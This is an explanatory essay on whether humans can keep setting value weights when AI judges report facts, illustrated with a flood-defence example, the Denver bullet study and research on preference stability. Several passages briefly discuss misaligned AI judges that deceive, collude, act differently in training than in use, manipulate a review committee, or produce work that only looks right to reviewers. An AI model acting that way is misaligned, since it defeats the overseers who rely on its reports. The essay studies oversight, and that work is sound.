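# Can humans keep setting the value weights as the outcomes being judged grow complex?

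## What does it mean to leave the values to humans and the facts to AI?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems on tasks people cannot evaluate unaided. One proposal divides the evaluation of an outcome between AI systems and people. The AI systems report the facts, such as how many deaths a policy would avert, what it would cost and how much habitat it would destroy. People decide how much each of those facts matters. This works only if people can still make those judgments when outcomes have dozens of aspects or are unlike anything they have experienced.

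### Work that people cannot check

Suppose a government asks an AI system for plans to defend a stretch of coast against flooding. The system returns two, each backed by thousands of pages of tidal modelling, engineering and cost estimates. Officials can read the summaries but can't work through the rest, and a plan with a mistake somewhere in those pages may read just as well as a sound one.

Developers face the same difficulty when they train AI systems on human ratings. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) points out that such training depends on people judging a model's outputs accurately, and that their feedback may become unreliable once models surpass them. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, as a mathematical proof does, from "fuzzy" tasks, which don't.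 People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. But on others their judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a large set of experiments implies about the safety of a new model. Training on human approval for these tasks rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

Researchers have defined the resulting problem in two main ways, both described in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as making effective use of limited human oversight, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) as overseeing AI that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. Many proposed methods break a hard task into pieces that people can check, or have AI systems criticise each other's work in front of a human.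 These methods are still largely experimental, and *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using them in production. Bowkis and colleagues add that some pieces of a divided task will require judgement on points where experts disagree.

An AI judge is an AI system that evaluates the output of another AI system. There is already some reason to prefer AI judges to human ones on questions of fact. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that a simple combination of human and AI judgements was 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items, which limits how much a better way of combining their judgements could add.

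The judge may itself be misaligned, though, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues warn in *Human-AI complementarity: a goal for amplified oversight* that AI systems could learn to collude or deceive, for example by behaving one way in training and another in use. If such a judge says that one flood plan is better, nobody can tell whether it found the sea walls stronger or gave money less weight than the government would. A factual finding covers only how an outcome does on a single attribute, so a second judge or an engineer with a sample of the calculations can contradict it. And as long as people set the weights, the judge has no direct say in how many dollars a life is worth.

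In *Human-AI complementarity for alignment*, Sampura Research, a nonprofit founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, makes a similar distinction between the judge and the specification it checks against. It notes that even a perfect judge lets bad behaviour through if the specification is wrong or incomplete. Value weights are part of the specification.

### The additive model

Public officials divided the work in this way long before AI judges existed. Dodgson, Spackman and colleagues (2009), in *Multi-criteria analysis*, a manual for the UK government, count it as an advantage of their method that decision makers can subcontract the measurement of performance to experts. The objectives and the weights remain the decision makers' own. For most purposes the manual recommends a simple additive formula:

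V(x) = Σ w_k v_k(x)

Here x is an option, and each k is an attribute on which people judge the outcome. The value function v_k converts the option's level on that attribute into a number from 0 (the worst level on the scale) to 1 (the best). The value weight w_k is how much a move from worst to best on that attribute counts relative to the same move on the others, and the weights add up to 1. The option's score is the sum of its values, each multiplied by its weight.

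Suppose the government settles on three attributes for the two flood plans. The judge supplies the levels, and the weight-setter, the person or group that chooses the weights, fills in the weights column. The figures in brackets are values on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Attribute | Worst level | Best level | Weight | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths averted | 0 | 200 | 0.5 | 120 (0.60) | 160 (0.80) |
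| Cost | $4bn | $0 | 0.3 | $1bn (0.75) | $3bn (0.25) |
| Wetland lost | 1,000 ha | 0 ha | 0.2 | 600 ha (0.40) | 100 ha (0.90) |

Plan A scores 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.605. Plan B scores 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.655, so it ranks higher. If one plan had been at least as good as the other on every attribute and better on at least one, which decision analysts call dominance, the government could have ranked them without weights. But A is cheaper, while B saves more lives and wetland, so someone has to set the weights.

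The weights also set prices. The values in the table rise in a straight line, so each death averted adds 0.5 ÷ 200 = 0.0025 to a plan's score, and each billion dollars saved adds 0.3 ÷ 4 = 0.075. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a trade-off rate, the amount of one attribute that is worth one unit of another under these weights. One death averted is worth one thirtieth of a billion dollars, or about $33m, and a hectare of wetland is worth about $2.7m by the same arithmetic. The person who chose the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 may never have noticed either price.

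The weight-setter also might not know why B won. B costs $2bn more than A. At these rates, the 40 extra lives it saves are worth about $1.33bn, which is not enough to cover the difference. The 500 hectares of wetland it spares are worth another $1.33bn, and the two together are enough. Someone who chose these weights to put lives first might be surprised that B would have lost without the wetland.

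An attribute's weight should depend on how much the options differ on it, as well as on how important it is in general. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) illustrates this with a family buying a car. Safety matters a great deal to the family, but if every car on the list is about equally safe, it should get a low weight because the difference between the best and the worst is negligible. Under the guidance, participants therefore compare the "swings" from worst to best on each attribute. They give the swing that matters most a weight of 100 and rate the others against it.

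The formula works only if people can score the options on one attribute without knowing how they score on the others. *Multi-criteria analysis* gives the example of a trifle: how much someone enjoys it depends on the proportions of jelly, custard and sponge, so adding up a separate value for the amount of each will rank trifles wrongly. When attributes interact like this, analysts can sometimes merge two of them into one, or reject every option that falls below a minimum. Otherwise they need a more complicated formula.

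People who set the weights can still be misled by false findings. If B would avert 130 deaths and the judge reports 160, B's true score is 0.58 and the government has picked the wrong plan under its own weights. Honest findings can also depend on values. *Science, Policy, and the Transparency of Values* argues that science and values cannot be sharply separated, partly because values affect what counts as sufficient evidence. To report "160 deaths averted", a judge has to choose a time horizon and a storm model, and decide whether to count people who die during evacuations. The split between values and facts is therefore a matter of degree, and it works better if people define the attributes closely and the judge reports its assumptions along with its numbers.

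### The same formula in AI evaluation

A version of this arrangement is already used to test AI systems. *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 203 tasks for AI agents that search the web and write reports. Human experts wrote 4,014 pass-or-fail criteria and gave each a weight between 0 and 1. An AI judge marks each criterion, and a report's score is the weighted share it passes. This is the additive model with value functions that are always 0 or 1. The best judge tested agreed with human labels about 84% of the time on a sample of 402 criteria. The experts had at first disagreed with each other on 65 of those criteria. This is an easy case because the experts could settle the right answers by discussion, which nobody could do with the flood plans.

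In other cases, people do less to set the weights. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators commonly give all criteria equal weight, which is also a choice and can be a bad one. In one of the paper's examples, a response that gets the capital of France wrong outscores a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. Some developers ask a language model for the weights instead, and Yang and colleagues derive theirs from a model's pairwise comparisons of criteria. They test the result against human preferences between responses, so people still supply the standard, but indirectly. Developers also use such scores as rewards in training, so the weights affect what the next model learns to do.

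It matters who sets the value weights. *AI-Based Thesis Assessment* (2026) compared an AI system's default weights for marking student theses with weights derived from human supervisors. The AI's defaults favoured higher-order analysis, while the supervisors gave more weight to how the student framed the problem, whether the sources were relevant and whether the methods were good. The gap was widest for introductions and literature reviews, which take the most interpretation to mark, and narrower for research design.

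### Authority and competence

The statement that humans should set the weights can combine a claim about authority, that human weights are the ones that ought to count, with a claim about competence, that humans are good at producing numbers that express what they care about. A minister can have every right to set the weights for flood defence and still write down 0.5 without knowing that it means $33m a life.

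Bridgers and colleagues drew this distinction after a critic objected to their claim that humans are "definitionally more accurate" than AI about human values. They granted that people can be inaccurate about their own values, especially under time pressure or without relevant expertise. But they argued that a value must be one humans actually hold to count as a human value, so humans remain the source of information about it, however hard that information is to extract. The critic agreed with this last point. Even extensive evidence of human incompetence would therefore not by itself transfer authority to anyone else. It would mean that the people in charge need help, or that their stated weights deserve less trust.

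Competence at setting value weights is harder to measure than competence at arithmetic, because there is no answer key. But we can compare what people say with what they say at other times or when they have more information. Such comparisons can test four things: whether people name the attributes that matter, whether their stated weights mean what they intend, whether their answers are stable over time, and whether they endorse those answers on reflection.

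In the additive model, an attribute that nobody mentions has a weight of zero. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to list every objective that mattered in choosing a business school, a decision they had recently made for themselves. The students then saw a master list of 28 objectives and ticked the relevant ones. The 62 who completed the task correctly ticked 13.6 on average, 7.6 of which they had not listed themselves. Seeing a printed list probably led students to tick some objectives that mattered little to them, but that can't explain the whole result, since 71% of the students had missed at least one of the five objectives they went on to rank highest, and 10% had missed their top one.

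A weight-setter needs to state weights that match what they intend, and the $33m figure is a test of that. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) identifies twelve errors that people often make in deciding how much of one objective would compensate for a loss on another. Suppose the official, asked directly, would pay no more than $10m to avert a death. If the rate between cost and wetland stays the same, the matching weights are roughly 0.23 for deaths averted, 0.46 for cost and 0.31 for wetland. Giving cost twice the weight of deaths looks callous, but it follows from the lengths of the scales. The cost scale runs to $4bn, which at $10m per death is equivalent to averting 400 deaths, twice as many as the deaths scale covers. With these weights Plan A wins, by 0.61 to 0.58. People tend to adjust too little for the length of a scale, so an official who means $10m could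 easily still give deaths a weight of 0.5.

Weights are stable over time if the same person gives them again when nothing relevant has changed. If an official gives deaths a weight of 0.5 in March and 0.3 in June, having learned nothing in between, no one can tell which number to use. Changing one's mind for a reason is different, and Bridgers and colleagues expect human values to keep evolving. But reasoned changes can be hard to tell from arbitrary ones, because, as their critic observed, people's conclusions shift with semi-arbitrary things like their reading lists or the framing of an argument. Stability also doesn't show that someone understands a weight, since an official could write 0.5 every year for a decade without learning how it affects outcomes.

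Reflective endorsement means still accepting one's weights after seeing what they imply and hearing the objections. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes a more demanding ideal: the answer a person would give with their biases pointed out, all the world's knowledge available and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium, and Irving and Askell are unsure that it is well defined for actual humans. Reflective endorsement needs only a meeting in which someone shows the official the $33m, the $2.7m a hectare and the case for a lower figure, and the official either keeps the weights or changes them. Two officials could each endorse their own weights after such a meeting and still disagree, as Irving and Askell expect people to do even at equilibrium. Both would have shown competence, and the government would still have to decide whose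 weights to use.

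## Why might humans keep the value side even when the task is beyond them?

A minister who can't follow the tidal modelling behind a flood plan might still be the right person to decide how many dollars a life is worth. Several researchers and legal scholars think people could keep making such decisions no matter how much better AI gets at the modelling. Some of their reasons concern who has the right to set the weights, and others who would set them well.

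### Humans as the source of human values

Besides arguing that humans are by definition more accurate about human values, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a practical reason for keeping people involved. They thought an AI was unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them, although they allowed that AI systems might get quite good at predicting what people would approve of in unfamiliar scenarios. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, the paper that grew out of the same work, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) also call human feedback critical for aligning AI systems with human values.

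A critic thought the definition, which makes people always right about their own values, was convenient for easy questions but failed on hard ones. People sometimes reject their own answers. Suppose an official gives deaths averted a weight of 0.5, then says that an AI's estimate of 0.3 is closer to what the official really values. Under the definition, both numbers are correct even though they conflict.

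Bridgers and colleagues made a narrower claim in reply, that a human value must be one humans actually hold. This is hard to deny, but it only rules out actions that no human would endorse, even under the best conditions for judging them. Some people would endorse spending $33m to avert a death, and others would stop at $10m. Those two figures lead to different flood plans, and both are consistent with the claim.

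It also doesn't follow that people have to do the measuring. A patient's blood pressure belongs to the patient, but a nurse with a cuff measures it better. The critic argued that a committee reviewing an AI's proposals is a physical system, so an AI good at predicting physical systems could predict the committee's verdict and act on it. If the prediction were accurate, the committee wouldn't need to meet. The critic thought this might even be safer, because an AI could manipulate a real committee.

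Bridgers and colleagues asked how anyone would know whether an AI's predictions of people's verdicts were accurate. The only way to check them is against what people actually conclude. They accepted that an AI that passed such checks would need less human input afterwards, but they thought some would still be necessary because values change over time and a system can drift away from them.

This is a good reply, but it leaves people with a smaller job than setting the weights for every decision, since they would supply only enough verdicts to test the AI. The test also depends on those verdicts being reliable. If a committee's conclusions depend on how the question is framed, a mismatch between its verdict and the AI's could be the fault of either. Bridgers and colleagues hoped to improve the verdicts with expert judgement, deliberation and AI assistance. The critic called this plan "doomed",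 partly because people are inconsistent even in neutral settings, and partly because someone might regard snap judgements as an important part of being human. The critic preferred to have AI learn a notion of human values that is robust to inconsistency and disagreement.

### Complicated plans, familiar ends

A flood plan is hard to judge mostly because of the facts involved, such as how storm surges behave. Officials can care whether people drown without understanding those facts. If an AI can reduce thousands of pages to deaths averted, dollars spent and hectares of wetland lost, officials can choose among outcomes they already understand. The plan could then become ten times as complicated without making their choice harder.

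*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives four reasons why people may answer questions about values wrongly, and two of them fit this argument well. People may lack specialist knowledge, such as the medical knowledge needed to judge whether an injury amounts to malpractice. Or the question may take more computation than they can manage, such as how to design the best transit system. A reliable AI judge could help with both. It would help less with the other two, which are that people are biased and that the right answer can depend on a community's customs.

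Irving and Askell also give an example in which the reduction works. Someone choosing between holidays in Alaska and Bali knows roughly what they like but little about the destinations. Two AI systems debate the choice, which comes to depend on whether a passport will arrive in time. The traveller can decide without learning anything about passport offices, because the AI systems have connected the unfamiliar fact to something the traveller already wants.

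In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes concluded that people, especially experts, are much better at selecting and coding information than at combining it. Some evidence for this comes from a study he describes by Einhorn, in which expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but the coded features did once a statistical model combined them.

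The additive model seems to suit people with this mix of skills, since they choose the attributes and a formula adds them up. But in Einhorn's study the weights came from the survival data, not from the doctors. No such data exist for a flood plan, because no later event will show what a hectare of wetland was worth. The study therefore supports letting people choose the attributes, but it is little evidence of how well they would weight them. People need help even with choosing attributes, since the MBA students in Bond and colleagues' experiment failed to list many of their own objectives.

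The reduction also has to be complete. Suppose Plan B would move 300 families out of a village, but nobody listed displacement as an attribute. The officials could weigh the three numbers perfectly and still approve a plan they would have rejected had they known. They couldn't discover the omission by reading the plan, because they turned to the AI to avoid reading it. Someone therefore has to ask the AI what else would change under each plan, including effects that no one asked it to measure. The argument also doesn't apply when an outcome has no familiar description.

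People can also be familiar with two outcomes but not with weighing one against the other. Everyone knows what a death is and what a dollar is, but few people have had to decide how many dollars to spend to prevent a death.

### Who is entitled to decide

Some trade-offs may be for people to make, whether or not they are good at it. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, sorts government agencies' work by how much AI could help. AI could do a great deal when an agency decides whether an applicant meets the legal definition of disability, because the criteria are fairly settled. When an agency writes a technical rule, AI could make the evidence easier to inspect. But some decisions depend on values on which reasonable people disagree, such as how to balance drug safety against patients' access, or privacy against security. Caputo argues that these decisions need a democratic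 legitimacy that technical systems, "no matter how capable, cannot supply".

Caputo warns that an AI which resolved such questions without human participation could engage in "values laundering", hiding a choice about values behind an appearance of neutrality. If an AI told the government that Plan B was optimal, it might have settled on $33m a life without anyone having voted for that figure or even seen it. Caputo would have the AI set out the trade-off, identify who gains and loses under each option, and leave the decision to democratic institutions. Caputo acknowledges that the danger predates AI, since critics have said much the same about scientific advisers.

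In *How to Define the Enduring Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) also separates factual questions, such as whether a tumour is cancerous, from value questions, such as what immigration policy a country should have. Chess computers overtook the best humans in the 1990s. For a while a good player working with a good computer could beat either alone, but now the best computer wins. Schneier expects AI to follow the same path on most factual tasks. He writes that value judgements, though, "will likely remain our domain", with machines applying the rules that people settle on and referring hard cases back to them.

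A chess game ends with a winner, so everyone can see who plays better. Immigration policy involves conflicts over values, which no result can settle in this way, and that difference supports this prediction. When one neighbour wants to play music and another wants quiet, for example, no outcome will show that either was wrong to want it. An AI could predict noise levels far better than either neighbour and still have no claim to decide between them. The argument also doesn't depend on people being skilled, since voters keep their votes even if they are bad at arithmetic.

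Keeping the value side does depend on humans understanding what they are deciding. Caputo describes how American courts, faced with regulations too technical for judges to assess, fell back on checking that agencies had followed the right procedures. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted during the deliberations over one such case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." A minister could fall into the same habit with an AI, formally holding the authority but approving whatever the AI recommended. Caputo therefore treats outsiders' ability to understand a decision as a precondition for holding anyone accountable for it.

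It can also be hard to tell which decisions need a democratic answer. Technical rulemaking, as Caputo describes it, includes judgements about how much cost a given reduction in risk justifies, and those are in effect value weights. An agency that kept AI away from openly political questions could still let it set hundreds of small trade-off rates inside technical rules.

Democratic legitimacy also requires more than having a human choose the weights. For example, nobody elected the engineer who picks the weights in a formula for training a model. At most, the argument from legitimacy supports giving authority over public trade-offs to people with a public mandate. Like the argument from definition, it gives no reason to expect that the weights they choose will express what they care about. Judging whether the weights do requires evidence from cases in which people have tried to divide the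 work this way.

### The Denver bullet study

In 1974 the Denver police department decided to change its handgun ammunition. It argued that the conventional round-nosed bullet had too little "stopping effectiveness", the ability to prevent someone who has been shot from firing back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which was supposed to flatten on impact, and so stop people more effectively, penetrate less and ricochet less. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that hollow-point bullets were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets under another name and caused far worse injuries. The city held public hearings, and both sides turned to ballistics experts for support.

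The psychologist Kenneth Hammond and his colleague Leonard Adelman studied this dispute and, in their 1976 account, traced the deadlock to a confusion of roles. Everyone was arguing for or against particular bullets, which mixed up what a bullet does with what the police ought to want from it. Policy makers and ballistics experts were each doing the other's job, and doing it poorly.

Hammond and Adelman separated the value judgments from the technical ones. They first asked the policy makers what mattered, which gave three attributes: stopping effectiveness, the probability of serious injury and the probability of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each one. The ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders rose and fell together almost perfectly, and both depended heavily on how far a bullet penetrated. Stopping effectiveness depended more on the width of the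 entry wound. A bullet could therefore be good at stopping people without being unusually dangerous in other ways, which neither side had made clear.

The policy makers could not agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. Combining these with the experts' ratings led to a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the one then in use, with less risk of serious injury and less threat to bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the bullet the department had recommended. The City Council and the police accepted it, and the department put it into use.

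Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, call this perhaps the best known of the policy applications that Hammond's approach inspired. They also report the lessons Adelman drew from it in 1988. Policy makers should judge what ought to be, and technical experts should judge what is or will be. Analysts can build quantitative models of both kinds of judgement, combine them by formula to evaluate the options, and show everyone what their judgements imply. With an AI judge in place of the ballistics experts, this is very nearly the arrangement that people now propose for overseeing AI.

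Denver is a good precedent for separating facts from values, but a poor one for having people set weights. The new bullet scored better than the old one on all three attributes, so it would have ranked higher under any positive weights. Both camps could accept the change without settling how much risk to a bystander was worth how much protection for an officer.

The weights did affect the choice among the other candidates. Dawes notes that only eight bullets lay on the frontier, meaning that no other bullet was at least as good on both stopping effectiveness and harm and better on one of them. Any weights would have led to one of those eight, but which one could depend on the weights. Dawes uses the case to argue that the trick is to know which variables to look at and then how to add. This fits a wider claim that rough weights are often good enough.

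Equal weights were not neutral either. Write s for a bullet's value on stopping effectiveness, i for its value on injury and b for its value on harm to bystanders, so that a higher i or b means less harm. If b is almost the same as i, then

V = ⅓s + ⅓i + ⅓b ≈ ⅓s + ⅔i

and avoiding harm counts about twice as much as stopping effectiveness. Take two invented bullets, one with values of 0.9 for stopping and 0.45 for each kind of harm, and the other with 0.6 and 0.7. Equal weights on the three attributes favour the second, by 0.67 to 0.60. But if the analysts had merged the two kinds of harm into one attribute and then applied equal weights, the first would have won by 0.675 to 0.65. Counting both harms may well be right, since the person shot and the bystander are different people. But it takes a position on the very question that divided the city.

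The people in charge never had to defend that position. They could not agree on weights for even three familiar attributes, so they accepted a default that the researchers proposed. They then approved a bullet that was better than the old one in every respect they had named.

### Facts inside the values

Adelman's division of labour assumes that policy makers can state their values and leave the facts to others. Irving and Askell doubt that anyone can separate the two cleanly when building machine-learning models, because values are entangled with many facts about the world. They give the example of a rule that refers to gender, which an AI system can follow only if it recognises gender accurately. Buolamwini and Gebru found that several commercial classifiers with a 1% error rate on white men failed on black women up to 34% of the time. Even if people agreed entirely on the rule, a system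 could still apply it badly to some of the people it was meant to cover.

The same thing could happen to a value weight. Suppose the officials add an attribute for elderly residents cut off from medical care, and the AI identifies those residents from hospital records. The officials may give the attribute the weight they intend, but the AI will not count anyone who has never been to hospital.

Irving and Askell, however, are discussing a more ambitious project than setting weights. By "human values" they mean people's full set of detailed preferences, as opposed to general goals such as happiness or loyalty, and they want a model to learn those preferences from many human answers about which actions or outcomes are better. Each answer involves both factual and value judgments. A weight-setter only has to state how a handful of defined attributes trade off against each other. Much of the remaining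 detail goes into the definitions, such as who counts as cut off from care, which people can read and argue about.

A partial separation of facts from values can still be useful. In *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, Mazur (1981) argues that a "science court", in which expert judges would rule on factual disputes, would not need to separate the two completely, as long as it kept out blatant statements of value. The officials and the AI could work similarly. The claim "Plan B averts 160 deaths" involves some hidden choices, but an engineer can still test it more directly than anyone could test "Plan B is better".

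The objection does rule out having people fill in one column of the table and ignore the rest. They would also need a say in how the AI defines each attribute and which of its errors to look for. Buolamwini and Gebru found the 34% error rate because they examined black women separately, and a single rate for everyone could have hidden it. If the officials leave those choices to the AI, it will help decide whose losses appear in the table, even though it sets none of the weights.

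## Do people have stable weights, and can they state them?

Suppose the officials have agreed on the attributes and how the AI should measure them, and one official gives deaths averted a weight of 0.5. As before, that implies a price of about $33m per death. The official may have a settled view, say $10m, and have translated it badly into a weight. Or they may have had no view until they filled in the form, and would have given a different figure if asked a different question. There may also be no single price at which they would consider a death and a sum of money exactly equal.

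The remedy depends on which of these is true. If someone holds a weight but misreports it, better questions can recover it. If people make up their weights as they answer, a new question may just lead them to make up another, although they can do so with more or less care. If no single rate exists, any precise number overstates how definite the official's view is, and a range would be more honest.

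### Preferences made up on the spot

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed how much people's stated preferences can depend on the way they are asked. In a study published in 1973, they offered pairs of bets to gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In one pair, the first bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and one chance of losing 24. The second gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances of losing 5. When the gamblers chose between these two, they split about evenly. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

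A common explanation is that people who name a price for a gamble start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds, while people who choose between gambles focus more on the odds. The gamblers might still have had a true preference that one of the two tasks distorted, but nobody could tell which task. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argued that people often form a preference while answering, and that the preference depends partly on how they are asked.

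Constructed preferences aren't necessarily arbitrary. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, which are more basic. On this view, an official could have firm convictions about protecting people from floods and still have to work out, for the first time, how much that protection is worth in dollars.

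### The same kidney patients, ten times over

One way to test whether people have weights is to ask them the same question repeatedly. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had people choose which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six pairs, with the patients and their features reordered so that people would be less likely to notice the repetition. In the larger of the two experiments, the researchers analysed 52 people's answers. The patients differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected hours of work and obesity.

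On three pairs that almost everyone agreed about, participants gave their own most common answer more than 99% of the time. On three disputed pairs, they did so 86% to 88% of the time, where the lowest possible figure is 50%. Only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Predictions from two models of the same person matched on 79.6% of pairs, compared with 73.4% for models of two different people. Some of the mismatch within a person arises because each model was estimated from only 60 choices. To allow for this, the researchers simulated a participant who applied a fixed rule without error, and predictions from that participant's models matched on 88.6% of pairs. The nine-point gap between 88.6% and 79.6%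 suggests that people changed how they decided.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. On one disputed pair, people averaged 13.7 seconds on answers that departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds on the others. They changed their answers most when their own estimated weights gave the two patients nearly equal scores. Someone who finds two patients equally deserving can pick a different one each time without changing their weights, and little is lost by their own standards. But the choice still matters to the patients, as Boerstler and colleagues point out. Close calls also reveal the most about a person's weights, so inconsistent answers to them make the weights harder to estimate precisely. One response is to let people say they can't decide, which *Indecision Modeling* (2020) studies in kidney choices.

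*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found much the same. It analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions and who changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time on average. The people with the steadiest answers tended to rely more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. Those with the least steady answers kept shifting importance from one feature to another, and AI models trained on people's choices made more mistakes in predicting theirs, by 5 to 16 percentage points. Keswani and colleagues could not tell from the choices alone whether the steadiest group was getting tired or forming a clearer view. An AI that learned from these people should ignore the change if they were tired and follow it if their view was becoming clearer.

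People's reasons can help explain apparent inconsistencies in their choices. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), several participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while they were explaining themselves. One had ruled out a patient's expected working hours, then came back to them as a sign of how good life would be after the transplant. The feature carried information about something the participant did care about, but a record of the choices would have shown only an inconsistency.

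All of these choices were hypothetical, made by members of the public with nothing at stake. A minister with a real budget might choose more consistently, or might face pressures that no survey reproduces. Still, the results are consistent with people having rough weights that can settle clear cases but not close ones.

### Do people know their own weights?

Even someone with steady weights may be unable to describe them. In a 1954 study that Dhami and Mumpower recount, Todd asked ten clinicians to estimate the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to inkblots. A simple additive model of each clinician, built on half the patients, predicted that clinician's judgements of the other half well, with a median correlation of 0.85. This suggests the clinicians were applying something like a consistent set of weights, but they could not describe them accurately when they tried.

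The clinicians were estimating a fact, so their weights reflected what they considered good evidence. People might have better access to what they value. But *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977) describes six experiments from which Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people lack awareness of the factors that affect their judgements. Keswani and colleagues also asked the participants who finished all five sessions how much each feature had influenced them. The mismatch between these reports and their actual choices was largest among the people whose answers were most stable. These people used few features but reported using more, perhaps because they felt the others ought to matter.

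People seem to recognize their own weights more easily than they can describe them. Reilly and Doherty showed people several sets of weights and asked them to pick out their own, in a 1989 study and again in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992). According to Dhami and Mumpower, the participants were quite successful. This suggests that part of the difficulty is putting weights into numbers. Recognition may also be an easier test, because someone could pass it by knowing only which attribute they weighted most heavily.

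*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* used the same kind of test on prescribing by 32 British family doctors. The doctors were no better at recognising the policies they had stated than the ones researchers had derived statistically from their decisions.

A statistical model can also find weights in the choices of someone who doesn't use any. Boerstler and colleagues' simulated participant gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer, looked at dependents only if the waiting times were equal, and so on down a list. An additive model fitted to those choices would still produce a weight for each feature. If a real person decided this way, a poor match between stated and estimated weights would not show that the person lacked insight.

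### Swing weighting

People do badly when they write weights down directly, so decision analysts use procedures that break the task into comparisons. Swing weighting, the method in the UK guidance, would work like this on the flood plans.

The official starts by imagining a plan that is as bad as possible on every attribute. It averts no deaths, costs $4bn and destroys 1,000 hectares of wetland. The analyst offers to move one attribute from its worst level to its best, and the official says which move would be most valuable. Suppose the official picks deaths averted. The move from 0 to 200 deaths averted gets 100 points, and the official rates the other moves against it. If cutting the cost from $4bn to nothing seems 60% as valuable, that move gets 60 points. If saving all the wetland seems 40% as valuable, it gets 40. Dividing each score by the total of 200 gives the weights 0.5, 0.3 and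 0.2.

The official compares 200 lives with $4bn and never has to say whether lives matter more than money in general. The analyst can then convert the answer into a price per death averted. Sixty points for cost means that $4bn is worth 60% of 200 deaths averted, or 120 deaths, which gives the $33m. An official who would pay only $10m per death should instead give 100 points to cost, 50 to deaths averted and about 67 to wetland, which produces the weights that matched that price earlier.

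### When the scale changes and the weights do not

Suppose the analyst now notices that both plans cost between $1bn and $3bn, and shortens the cost scale to match. Plan A is now the best possible on cost, with a value of 1, and Plan B is the worst, with a value of 0. If the official keeps the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the scores become

Plan A: 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.68

Plan B: 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.58

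Plan A now wins, although B won on the old scale. The implied price of a death averted has halved to about $17m, even though the official hasn't changed their mind about anything. The gap between the worst and best cost is now $2bn instead of $4bn, so cost should have been given less weight. To keep the price at $33m, the official would need weights of about 0.59, 0.18 and 0.24, and B would then win again by 0.68 to 0.62.

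Experiments suggest that people don't make this correction fully. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), von Nitzsch and Weber varied the ranges and obtained weights in two ways, by asking people to give them directly as ratios and by inferring them through regression. People adjusted too little under both methods, though the error was smaller with regression. On an index where 1 means a full adjustment, the results ran from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

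Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, ran two experiments on three methods of setting weights: rating importance directly, swing weighting, and judging trade-offs between attributes. Direct ratings did not respond to the range of values an attribute could take. A later experiment, *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, found that swing and trade-off weights responded significantly more than direct ratios did, which is a good reason to prefer them. But Fischer also found that trade-off judgements gave the most important attribute more weight than either of the other methods, so an official who avoids direct ratings still has to choose between swing weighting and trade-offs.

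People who make these mistakes might really hold weights but misreport them. After two experiments, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, suggested that people have a plausible range in mind when they rate importance, and see no reason to change their ratings when the available options change. An official might be thinking of flood defences in general, which cost up to $4bn, even if the analyst's scale covers a different range. The analyst could then ask what range the official had in mind and convert the weights. However, von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better than the rest, which makes it less likely that this conversion would recover the weights people hold.

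### When a longer list gets more weight

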